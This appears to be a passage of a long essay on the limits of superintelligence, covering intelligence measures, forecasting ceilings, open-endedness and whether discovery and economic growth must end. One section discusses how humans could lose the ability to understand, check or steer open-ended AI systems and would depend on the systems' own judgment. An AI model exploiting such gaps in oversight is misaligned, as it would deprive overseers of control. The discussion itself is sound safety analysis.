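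Legg and Hutter acknowledged that a different machine could change the ranking of agents, though they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed that some choice of machine can bring any program's score as close to the maximum as desired, even if the program always presses the same button. One such machine gives a very short description to an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent does what that program would do, but gives no reward after the agent first does anything else. The choice of machine can also bring AIXI's score close to the minimum if AIXI still relies on a different machine.

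Excluding such a machine on principle requires a rule for which machines are natural, and Leike and Hutter report that nobody has found one. It isn't enough to say that nobody would choose a machine with the favored behavior built in. Until someone finds such a rule, the score is better as a way to think about generality than as an objective ranking.

A second objection is to the preference for simple tasks. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, know of no serious reason to believe that simpler environments are more likely to be real than complex ones. Some tasks must get more weight than others, because infinitely many equal weights can't add up to 1. But this doesn't show that simpler tasks should get more weight, because the weights could shrink along a list in some other order.

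Many of the tasks also have nothing to do with our world. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that you wouldn't want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI, because it would start out knowing nothing about roads. An ordinary driving program would drive much better, though it would do worse at almost everything else. Genewein and colleagues reply that the fair comparison is with an AIXI that has seen the same training data. They also consider counting only tasks of present or future human interest, but this would invalidate many of the proofs about AIXI, and someone would have to decide which tasks qualify.

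Finally, any single score relies on the assumption that performance on different tasks is comparable. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) identifies this assumption in the formula's weighted sum. Two agents with the same score could be good at almost entirely different things. In practice, it is often more useful to ask how much room there is for improvement on a particular task.

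### Tasks that leave no room at the top

In noughts and crosses, two players who make no mistakes always draw, so a superintelligence couldn't beat a careful ten-year-old. Chess leaves far more room to improve on human skill. Genewein and colleagues think that even a superintelligence couldn't play provably perfect chess, because that would take an exhaustive search of a vast number of positions. But today's programs don't need such a search to play far better than any person.

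This example also shows why it is hard to predict what a superintelligence could do. Theorems may show that a perfect solution is out of reach, but they seldom rule out a very good one. Genewein and colleagues add that for many problems, the only way to learn how good a shortcut can be is to find it and run it.

Forecasting has a different kind of ceiling, because chance limits even the best forecaster. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. If every event in a set has a 70% chance of happening and nobody can know more than that, the best score anyone can expect is 0.21.

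But events that look random to one forecaster may be partly predictable to another. Suppose that half of those events really have a 95% chance and the other half 45%. A forecaster who can't tell them apart does best by saying 70% every time, and scores 0.21, while one who can tell them apart scores 0.1475. Better information or reasoning can therefore lower what seemed to be the lowest possible score, but in some systems it helps very little. If small errors in a forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times as precise extend the forecast by only about 20 days.

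Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that people already perform close to the limit on some important tasks. They think chess, where machines are far better than people, is unusual. They predict that AI won't do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

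The evidence so far doesn't settle the matter. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute reported results from ForecastBench, which compares language models with superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of prediction. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best model 0.101, where lower is better. The best models were improving by about 0.016 a year, and a straight-line projection had them catching up in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. Matching the superforecasters wouldn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who deny only that AI can do much better. Whether the models' scores flatten out near 0.08 or keep falling will be a better test of their view.

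Dominitz and Manski describe a limit that comes from missing data rather than chance. Recent US election polls often have response rates below 2%. If 2% of people answer and 52% of those support a candidate, the candidate's support in the population could be anywhere from about 1% to 99%. Polling ten times as many people with the same response rate doesn't narrow this range. To narrow it, you need either another kind of data or an assumption about the people who didn't answer. For example, if support among them is within five percentage points of support among respondents, the true figure is between about 47% and 57%.

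The narrower range is only as credible as the assumption behind it, and Dominitz and Manski see no sign that current AI will choose such assumptions better than people do. A more capable system might still do better in other ways, such as by finding a new source of data. The limit on what can be learned from the original poll would remain, but it would matter less. In general, the limit on how well a system can do a task depends on how narrowly you define the task.

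Narayanan and Kapoor's view seems to conflict with that of Genewein and colleagues, who think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if you count groups of AI systems. Unlike people, digital systems can take in several books within seconds, think faster on faster hardware, hold far more in memory, and copy themselves along with everything they have learned. Each of these advantages grows with computing power.

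Both views can be true, because one is about performance across a very wide range of tasks and the other is about a few specific tasks. A system could match people at forecasting elections and still be far ahead of them at designing drugs. Even at forecasting, a machine that was only as accurate as a team of experts could be more useful, because it could produce thousands of forecasts every hour while the team might produce a few careful ones a week. The remaining disagreement is about which tasks matter most. If power depends mainly on predicting and persuading people, then low ceilings on those tasks would limit a superintelligence far more than the low ceiling on noughts and crosses does.

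### Are people universal explainers?

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that human understanding has no limit. In his view, people are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that can be explained. He bases this partly on an analogy with computers. Any general-purpose computer can run every program that any other can, given enough time and memory, so they differ only in speed and memory. Deutsch thinks minds are similar, and that a mind able to create new explanations can reach every kind of explanation. A machine could think faster or remember more than a person, but people could make up the difference by using computers themselves.

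The fact about computers alone doesn't prove this, because carrying out a program is different from understanding it. With enough paper and patience, you could work through every step of a chess program by hand without learning why its move was good. Deutsch therefore needs a separate argument that explanation is universal too, and nobody has proved a theorem for explanation comparable to Turing's for computation.

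Legg's result gives some reason for doubt. If a brain works like a program of limited size, there are patterns it could never learn to predict by itself. Deutsch could reply that explaining is more than predicting, and that people don't work by themselves. They write books, build instruments and learn from one another, which brings in outside information. This reply is partly convincing, but it makes universality a property of a civilization whose store of knowledge keeps growing, rather than of any one person.

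Differences in speed and memory can also determine what someone ever understands. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge announced in November 2026 is 17 million lines long. A person reading one line a minute for eight hours a day would need 97 years to finish it. Someone who read a thousand times as fast would need five weeks. A thousand ordinary readers could finish as quickly by dividing up the lines, but none of them would have read the whole proof.

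Deutsch could answer that people will find a shorter proof, as they often have, or that they will live longer. Either is possible in this case, but some truths have no short explanation. Chaitin's number Ω is an extreme example, since you can't derive its digits from anything much shorter than the digits themselves. And if the future allows only a finite amount of computation, some explanations would be available only to a mind fast enough to reach them in time.

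Deutsch may be right that no particular idea is beyond people in principle, but machines could still understand much that people never will. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to deny that millions of human-level systems, each running many times faster than a person, would together be superintelligent. They leave open whether today's models can form new basic concepts or are superhuman only in speed and memory.

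More memory could even be a disadvantage. Genewein and colleagues mention Neil Lawrence's argument that people form deep, general ideas partly because they can take in and communicate so little. A machine that could store all its observations might have less need to look for the law behind them. A machine trained on human writing may learn many of these ideas anyway, but it is unclear whether it would also learn the habit of forming them.

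### Must a superintelligence be open-ended?

The title of the paper by Hughes and colleagues states that open-endedness is essential for artificial superhuman intelligence. Their main argument is short:

1. By definition, a superhuman intelligence can do a wide range of tasks at a level that no human can match.
2. People and societies gain new knowledge and technology through open-ended invention.
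3. A superhuman intelligence must therefore be capable of open-ended invention too.

The conclusion follows only if the "wide range of tasks" in the first premise includes making discoveries. If it does, the conclusion is nearly true by definition. If it doesn't, a system could diagnose illnesses, write software and argue legal cases better than anyone alive while using only what people already know. Most people would call such a system superhuman, even if it never discovered anything.

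The second premise is true of societies over centuries, but less clearly of individuals. A scientist may make important discoveries for forty years and then stop. A system could do better than every individual scientist and still run out of ideas after a hundred years. Genewein and colleagues set a higher standard, under which a superintelligence must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with 2010 technology, and must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. A system that met this standard would almost certainly have to make discoveries, but only for as long as each problem lasted. In the terms of Hughes and colleagues, it would need to be open-ended only over a finite period.

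AIXI has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, but that doesn't guarantee endless novelty. Genewein and colleagues explain that it explores only when it expects the knowledge to increase its reward, and stops once it is certain enough about its environment. In a world consisting only of noughts and crosses, it would learn the game and then play it the same way forever. Whether an intelligent agent keeps discovering things therefore depends on its environment and goals as well as its intelligence. Genewein and colleagues also describe agents whose goal is knowledge itself, which choose whatever they expect to reduce their uncertainty most. Such agents have a reason to keep exploring as long as there is anything left to learn.

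Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness also has a problem, because it requires people to be able to learn from what a system produces. A superintelligence might make discoveries too advanced for people to follow, and it would then fail this requirement for human observers. Hughes and colleagues recognize that a machine with a better memory might still count as open-ended by its own judgment after people had stopped seeing it that way. But the argument then supports a weaker claim, that a superintelligence must be open-ended for some observer, who may not be human.

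Their case is most convincing for a system meant to take over the work of science. Such a system has to go beyond the knowledge it started with, so it needs to test its own ideas against evidence and learn from the results. Their case is much less convincing as a claim about every system that outperforms people across many tasks.

### When people can no longer learn from the results

Hughes and colleagues expect superintelligence to interest people only as long as they can learn to understand it. An average Go player eventually stops learning from AlphaGo's games, even though the program is still improving. If AI took over much of science, everyone could end up in that player's position. Discoveries would continue, but reading about earlier ones would no longer help people understand the next.

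People might not notice how capable the system had become. Genewein and colleagues point out that you couldn't recognize a superintelligence by giving it everyday tasks, and that nobody yet has a test of general ability far above the human level. You can compare two programs at a single game by having them play each other, but there is no such contest for intelligence in general.

For oversight, this is more serious than a loss of interest. Hughes and colleagues argue that people can give a system informed direction only if they understand, at least partly, why its new artifacts matter. They conclude that any open-ended system worth building must "bring human observers along with it". One approach is interpretability research, the study of what happens inside a model. At present this would take a formidable effort in every new field, so Hughes and colleagues hope that AI can automate it.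 But a tool that could explain anything an open-ended system produced would have to be a universal explainer, in Deutsch's sense. Another approach is to build systems whose goal includes teaching people. This could help a great deal, but people would still have limited time to learn.

People can sometimes check a result they don't understand, as independent mathematicians did when they ran checking programs on Alpöge's proof. This worked because they knew exactly which statement the proof had to establish, and because the programs were much simpler than the proof. But an open-ended system also chooses its own questions. If it designs a new microbe, no one has a complete list of the things the microbe mustn't do, so a program has no single statement to check.

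Adrien Ecoffet, Jeff Clune and Joel Lehman describe a tension between control and creativity in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020). An open-ended search is valuable because it finds things nobody expected, but this also makes it hard to predict whether what it finds will be safe. Rules strict enough to make the search predictable could also prevent the discoveries it was meant to produce. In *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (2025), Ivaxi Sheth and colleagues similarly argue that a system that keeps changing as it builds on its own results may become harder to predict, control and keep in line with human goals, and that researchers haven't studied these risks enough. Passing a safety test today may be weak evidence of how such a system will behave after a year of new discoveries.

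The problem is worse for open-ended systems than for ordinary AI agents because, as Hughes and colleagues note, open-ended systems often have no well-defined objective for people to correct. People could steer the search by choosing which results it builds on, as visitors to Picbreeder did. But no one can look through millions of artifacts, so the system would have to point out the unexpected and important ones. People would then depend on the system's judgment of what they needed to see.

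The tension between control and creativity is less severe if people let a system explore ideas freely but restrict what it can do with them. For example, a program could explore any molecule in simulation, while a laboratory made only the ones that people had approved. This protects against actions that the system takes by itself, and it limits creativity little in fields where simulations are good. But people still have to judge whether each molecule is safe. They could approve a molecule only after someone had worked out what it does, but discovery in the laboratory would then go no faster than human learning. A company or country that skipped this step could get ahead of those that didn't.

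## How much is left to know and to do?

Even a company that let its machines run ahead of human understanding would be limited by how much there is to discover, and nobody knows how much that is. The physicist David Deutsch thinks there will always be more. The economist Robin Hanson expects our descendants to find most of what is useful fairly soon on a cosmic timescale. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the long-term future of AI, thinks the answer depends partly on how large minds can become.

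### Will there always be another problem?

Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* that problems are inevitable and soluble. They are inevitable because human knowledge always contains mistakes and gaps, and solving one problem tends to expose others. For example, once vaccines and antibiotics kept most children alive, far more people lived long enough to get cancer or dementia. Deutsch would count that as progress, because the new problems are better to have.

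He thinks problems are soluble because any physical change that people might want is either against the laws of nature or achievable with the right knowledge. If nobody could ever bring about some change, however much they knew, that regularity would be a law of nature. This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks some achievable things will stay out of reach forever. But it doesn't show when any problem will be solved, or that the number of achievable things is infinite.

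The claim that discovery never ends therefore depends on problems being inevitable, and the evidence for that is mostly the history of science so far. Even if new problems keep coming, they could matter less and less. Deutsch would answer that nobody can judge how important an explanation is before someone has thought of it. No physicist in 1890 could have said how much quantum mechanics would matter. This uncertainty is an equally good reason to doubt both Horgan's claim that the greatest discoveries are over and any promise that more are coming.

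Deutsch's argument also requires that thought can continue forever, which the universe's accelerating expansion seems to rule out. He replies that physicists don't know what drives the acceleration, and speculates that it might one day supply the energy for endless thought.

### Could technology be finished?

Hanson, quoted in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth*, reaches the opposite conclusion by arithmetic. The world economy doubles roughly every 15 years, and at that rate it would grow by a factor of 10^200 in 10,000 years. But our galaxy has only about 10^70 atoms, so each atom would have to support 10^130 economies the size of today's. Growth must therefore slow down long before then. Since innovation drives most long-run growth, Hanson expects people to find most useful innovations within roughly 10,000 years, which is less than a millionth of the age of the universe.

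The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the end point "technological maturity", the stage at which a civilization's productivity and control over nature are close to the highest that anyone could achieve. Some technologies are already close to their limits. A message from London to New York took about ten days by steamship in 1860 and takes about 0.03 seconds by cable today, which is roughly 30 million times faster. Because nothing travels faster than light, a message between the two cities along the Earth's surface can never take less than about 0.019 seconds.

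One mature technology doesn't show that all technologies will mature, since people also invent new things to do. Someone who agrees with Bostrom could answer that every invention needs matter, energy and computation, and that physics limits all three. Those limits make it plausible that overall power over nature has a ceiling, but we can infer much less from them about how many worthwhile things people could do with that power.

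### Do interesting things run out?

Bostrom takes up this question in *Deep Utopia* (2024), which imagines life in a "solved world", where machines can do everything people need done. He distinguishes the feeling of boredom from the question of whether anything left deserves interest. A civilization with mature technology could presumably adjust people's brains so they never felt bored, but someone who gazed at a wall in fascination for a thousand years would still be missing something.

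One of his examples suggests that the supply of very interesting things shrinks early. A small child discovers that objects continue to exist when out of sight and that other people have minds. Few adults learn anything as fundamental. The same might happen to a civilization once it has discovered evolution and the laws of physics. But adults rarely find everything after childhood dull, so a shortage of fundamental discoveries doesn't have to mean a shortage of interesting ones. People could also keep making discoveries of their own in a civilization that had learned everything, just as Newton's laws are new to every student who first learns them.

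In a series of essays on "fun theory", published in 2008 and 2009, Yudkowsky asks how large the supply of fun is. He argues that learning is enjoyable but also uses up the supply, and that faster learners use it up sooner. A child can enjoy dozens of games of noughts and crosses, but once the child understands why careful players always draw, the remaining games are all the same.

But more intelligent minds can also enjoy more. Chimpanzees can't play chess, and Yudkowsky thinks the gap between what people and chimpanzees can enjoy is much larger than the gap in their brain sizes. If so, a mind that kept growing could gain new possibilities far faster than it used them up. He cites the busy beaver function as an endless source of insights that no general insight could replace.

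But growing takes matter, and Yudkowsky recognizes that this could set a limit. Suppose a mind starts with the roughly 10^28 atoms of a human body and needs 2% more each year for its life to stay good. It would need the whole galaxy after about 4,900 years. If it instead needed only 10^28 extra atoms each year, the galaxy could supply it for 10^42 years. How long the supply lasts depends almost entirely on how much new value each addition to the mind makes possible, and nobody knows how to measure that.

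### Two percent a year for 8,200 years

In *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, tests the same limit with slower growth than Hanson's. He assumes 2% a year, roughly the recent rate in the United States. An economy growing at this rate doubles about every 35 years. After 8,200 years, it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its original size.

Karnofsky's high estimate for the number of atoms in the galaxy is 5.4 × 10^69, which treats the galaxy's entire mass as hydrogen, the lightest element. Each atom would therefore have to support about six economies the size of today's. Matter from other galaxies couldn't help in time, because even light couldn't leave ours in 8,200 years. Energy could run out sooner. He cites another calculation in which energy use grows by 2.3% a year and equals the output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500 years.

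The exact growth rate changes the date but not the conclusion:

| Growth | Time until the economy is 10^70 times as large |
|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 161,000 years |
| 1% a year | 16,200 years |
| 2% a year | 8,100 years |
| Doubling every year | 233 years |
| Doubling every month | 19 years |

A higher limit would not prolong growth much either. With a million times as much matter, 2% annual growth could last about 700 years longer, and an economy that doubled every year could keep growing for another 20 years.

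All of this applies only to growth by a constant percentage. Suppose the economy instead added a fixed amount each year, equal to 2% of today's output. It would be 165 times its present size after 8,200 years and about 20 million times its present size after a billion years, and a shortage of atoms wouldn't stop it. Hanson's arithmetic is also limited to percentage growth. It gives a good reason to expect that growth rate to fall towards zero, but people could keep making as many useful discoveries each year as they do now.

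### Does a limit on matter limit value or knowledge?

One objection is that value can grow without using more matter. A better song may use no more atoms than a worse one. Karnofsky responds in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"* by imagining how much better things would have to get. Suppose that the best second of your life was worth as much as everything the world produces in a year, and that every atom in the galaxy was a person having a full year of such seconds. The total would be about 3 × 10^77 times the value of today's economy. (Karnofsky's figure is ten times higher, because he counts too many seconds in a year.) Growth of 2% a year would reach this total in about 9,000 years. For that growth to continue for another 1,200 years, each person's year would have to become 20 billion times better.

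Karnofsky accepts that this doesn't prove value has a limit, but he asks why anyone would expect a trend only a couple of centuries old to continue for another 10,000 years. He also thinks a civilization able to create such experiences would have to understand very well what it valued and how to arrange matter to get it. It would then probably approach the best possible arrangement quickly instead of improving by 2% a year for millennia.

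That argument is persuasive if, as Karnofsky assumes, growth means that people get 2% more of whatever they really value. Economic statistics measure something narrower. Statisticians compare prices and quantities over short periods and multiply the changes together. If phones got 10% better every year, the official figure could in principle keep growing, even if nobody could say what a phone 10^70 times as good would be like. Growth might therefore continue in the statistics after it had stopped meaning much, so rising numbers would be a poor defense of endless progress.

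For knowledge, the limit depends even more on whether growth is steady or exponential. Suppose that each atom in the galaxy could store one bit, and that recording a discovery takes a million bits, about as much as a short book. The galaxy would then have room for 10^64 discoveries, more than any present-day scientist could need. Filling it at a billion discoveries a second would take about 3 × 10^47 years, if the energy lasted that long. But if people started with a billion discoveries and the total grew by 2% a year, they would run out of room after about 6,400 years.

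### What if ideas were plentiful?

Even a vast supply of good ideas would be useless without the means to carry them out. Hemanth Asirvatham and Elliott Mokski of OpenAI discuss this in *The Eternal Complement*, published on OpenAI's blog *Intelligence Age* on October 1, 2026. Essays on the blog give their authors' views, not the company's (Ball, 2026, *Introducing Intelligence Age*). In economics, two things are complements if having more of one makes the other more valuable. A telescope and a good question about the stars are complements because each is worth more to someone who has the other.

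Asirvatham and Mokski argue that discovery now requires much more than it once did. Galileo needed two lenses and a tube, while the James Webb Space Telescope cost $10 billion and involved more than 300 organizations in 14 countries. Besides equipment, such a project needs money, laws, supply chains and a great deal of administration. They call the ability to make all this work "institutional intelligence".

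They expect AI to ease this shortage at first and perhaps to bring it back later. AI already lets one person write software or build a prototype that once took an organization. When ideas are easy to carry out, the scarce skill is judging which are worth pursuing. But if AI also starts to propose thousands of research programs, there may be far more good ideas than laboratories, factories and power stations can support.

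What happens then depends on how much reasoning can discover without new experiments. A "civilization of depth" learns mostly by reasoning and by getting more out of evidence it already has, and it chooses its experiments so well that it needs few. A laboratory studying dark matter, for instance, could test its hypotheses in simulations and against old data, then make only the handful of new observations needed to settle the question. In a "civilization of width", nature is too complicated for this, and each advance requires more experiments, machines and people. A superintelligence might plan experiments in an afternoon that would still take a century to run.

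Asirvatham and Mokski compare the path of depth to a jigsaw puzzle, which is hard in the middle but gets easier near the end, when the gaps show what is missing. Dmitri Mendeleev used gaps in his periodic table to predict undiscovered elements, and physicists had reason to expect the Higgs boson decades before they detected it.

The comparison assumes one picture of fixed size, which Deutsch would deny. Mendeleev's table is also a less encouraging example than it looks. It had gaps for several missing elements but no column for the noble gases, such as argon and neon, which chemists discovered in the 1890s. A partly finished pattern helps people find the pieces that fit it, but can give them no hint that other pieces exist.

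The case that discovery will keep requiring many experiments is strongest in medicine. Researchers can screen drugs on a computer, but simulations of the body are still too crude to replace large human trials. Better methods can even increase the demand for experiments, because cheaper experiments make more questions worth testing and better instruments reveal new ones.

### How much can faster thinking speed up discovery?

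Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to calculate how much faster a whole job gets when only part of it speeds up. If a share p of the work becomes s times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole job becomes 1/((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. Suppose a new drug takes ten years, four for design and analysis and six for trials. If AI did the design and analysis a thousand times as fast, the drug would still take just over six years.

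| Share of the work that AI speeds up | Overall speed-up if AI is 10 times as fast | If AI is 1,000 times as fast | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 100 |

The formula assumes that AI doesn't change the remaining work, but a civilization of depth would change it. If one drug in ten passes its trials and better reasoning raises this to five in ten, the same number of trials yields five times as many drugs. Society could also run more trials at once. Neither change would shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years. Discoveries per year could therefore rise a great deal, while chains of discoveries in which each result has to come before the next would remain slow.

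Genewein and colleagues similarly note that progress will depend heavily on how many machines AI can act through in the physical world, what those machines can do, and which laws and regulations apply. They also warn that superintelligence wouldn't be omnipotent and might fail to cure aging, upload human brains or restore the climate to its pre-industrial state. Some of these failures could be permanent, if physics forbids the goal, but others might be overcome with more equipment or time.

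The mathematical results of 2026 don't show which kind of civilization AI will produce, because mathematics needs almost no experiments and so both accounts predict that it would speed up early. Progress in biology or materials science would be a better test. It would support the depth account if AI mainly reduced the number of experiments needed for each useful result, and the width account if AI mainly increased the number of experiments people want to run.

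### What do the answers imply for forecasts?

If Hanson and Bostrom are right, AI-driven progress will follow an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then nearly flat. Faster research would reach the flat part sooner. If AI made all research a thousand times as fast, 10,000 years of progress at today's pace would take ten years, and people alive now might see technology mature. If experiments limited the speed-up to a factor of ten, the same progress would take a thousand years.

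Genewein and colleagues also expect frictions to produce an S-shaped curve, but they don't know when growth would slow. They estimate that "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing power with the efficiency of the programs that use it, grows about tenfold each year. Each year, chips improve by a factor of 1.5, spending on them rises by a factor of 2.5, and programs become 3 times as efficient, which multiplies to 11.25 before rounding down. If this continued for another decade, effective compute would grow by a factor of ten billion.

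Spending will probably stop growing that fast well before the decade is over. Growing by a factor of 2.5 each year would multiply it by about 9,500 in ten years. If annual spending started at $100 billion, it would reach about eight times the size of today's world economy. Better chips and programs could continue to improve AI after spending growth slows, but the improvement would be slower. AI's abilities may also grow more slowly than the computing behind them. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute as the last, even tenfold growth in compute every year produces only one step a year.

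Karnofsky thinks a period of much faster growth is more likely than a gradual slowdown, because growth has accelerated over the long run. He cites a curve, fitted to past economic output by the economist David Roodman, that reaches infinity this century. He reads this as a sign that growth will be very fast until the economy reaches its limits. But such curves are poor guides to timing, as von Foerster's failed prediction of when the population would become infinite showed. Karnofsky's arithmetic is more useful for showing how brief a period of explosive growth could be. He also considers a third possibility, that a catastrophe ends progress long before discoveries run out.

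Yudkowsky's view suggests that progress would be more uneven. Minds of a given size would gradually use up what they could discover or enjoy, and larger minds would then find more. A slowdown might therefore mean only that today's systems had reached their limit, and forecasters would need to watch whether larger ones resumed progress. Matter and energy would still limit how often larger minds could do this.

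Deutsch offers no timetable, because he thinks nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. Predicting a discovery in detail would mean having already made it. On his view, a plateau in one technology, or even in every known technology, wouldn't show that discovery was ending, because the next important problem might be one that nobody can yet state.
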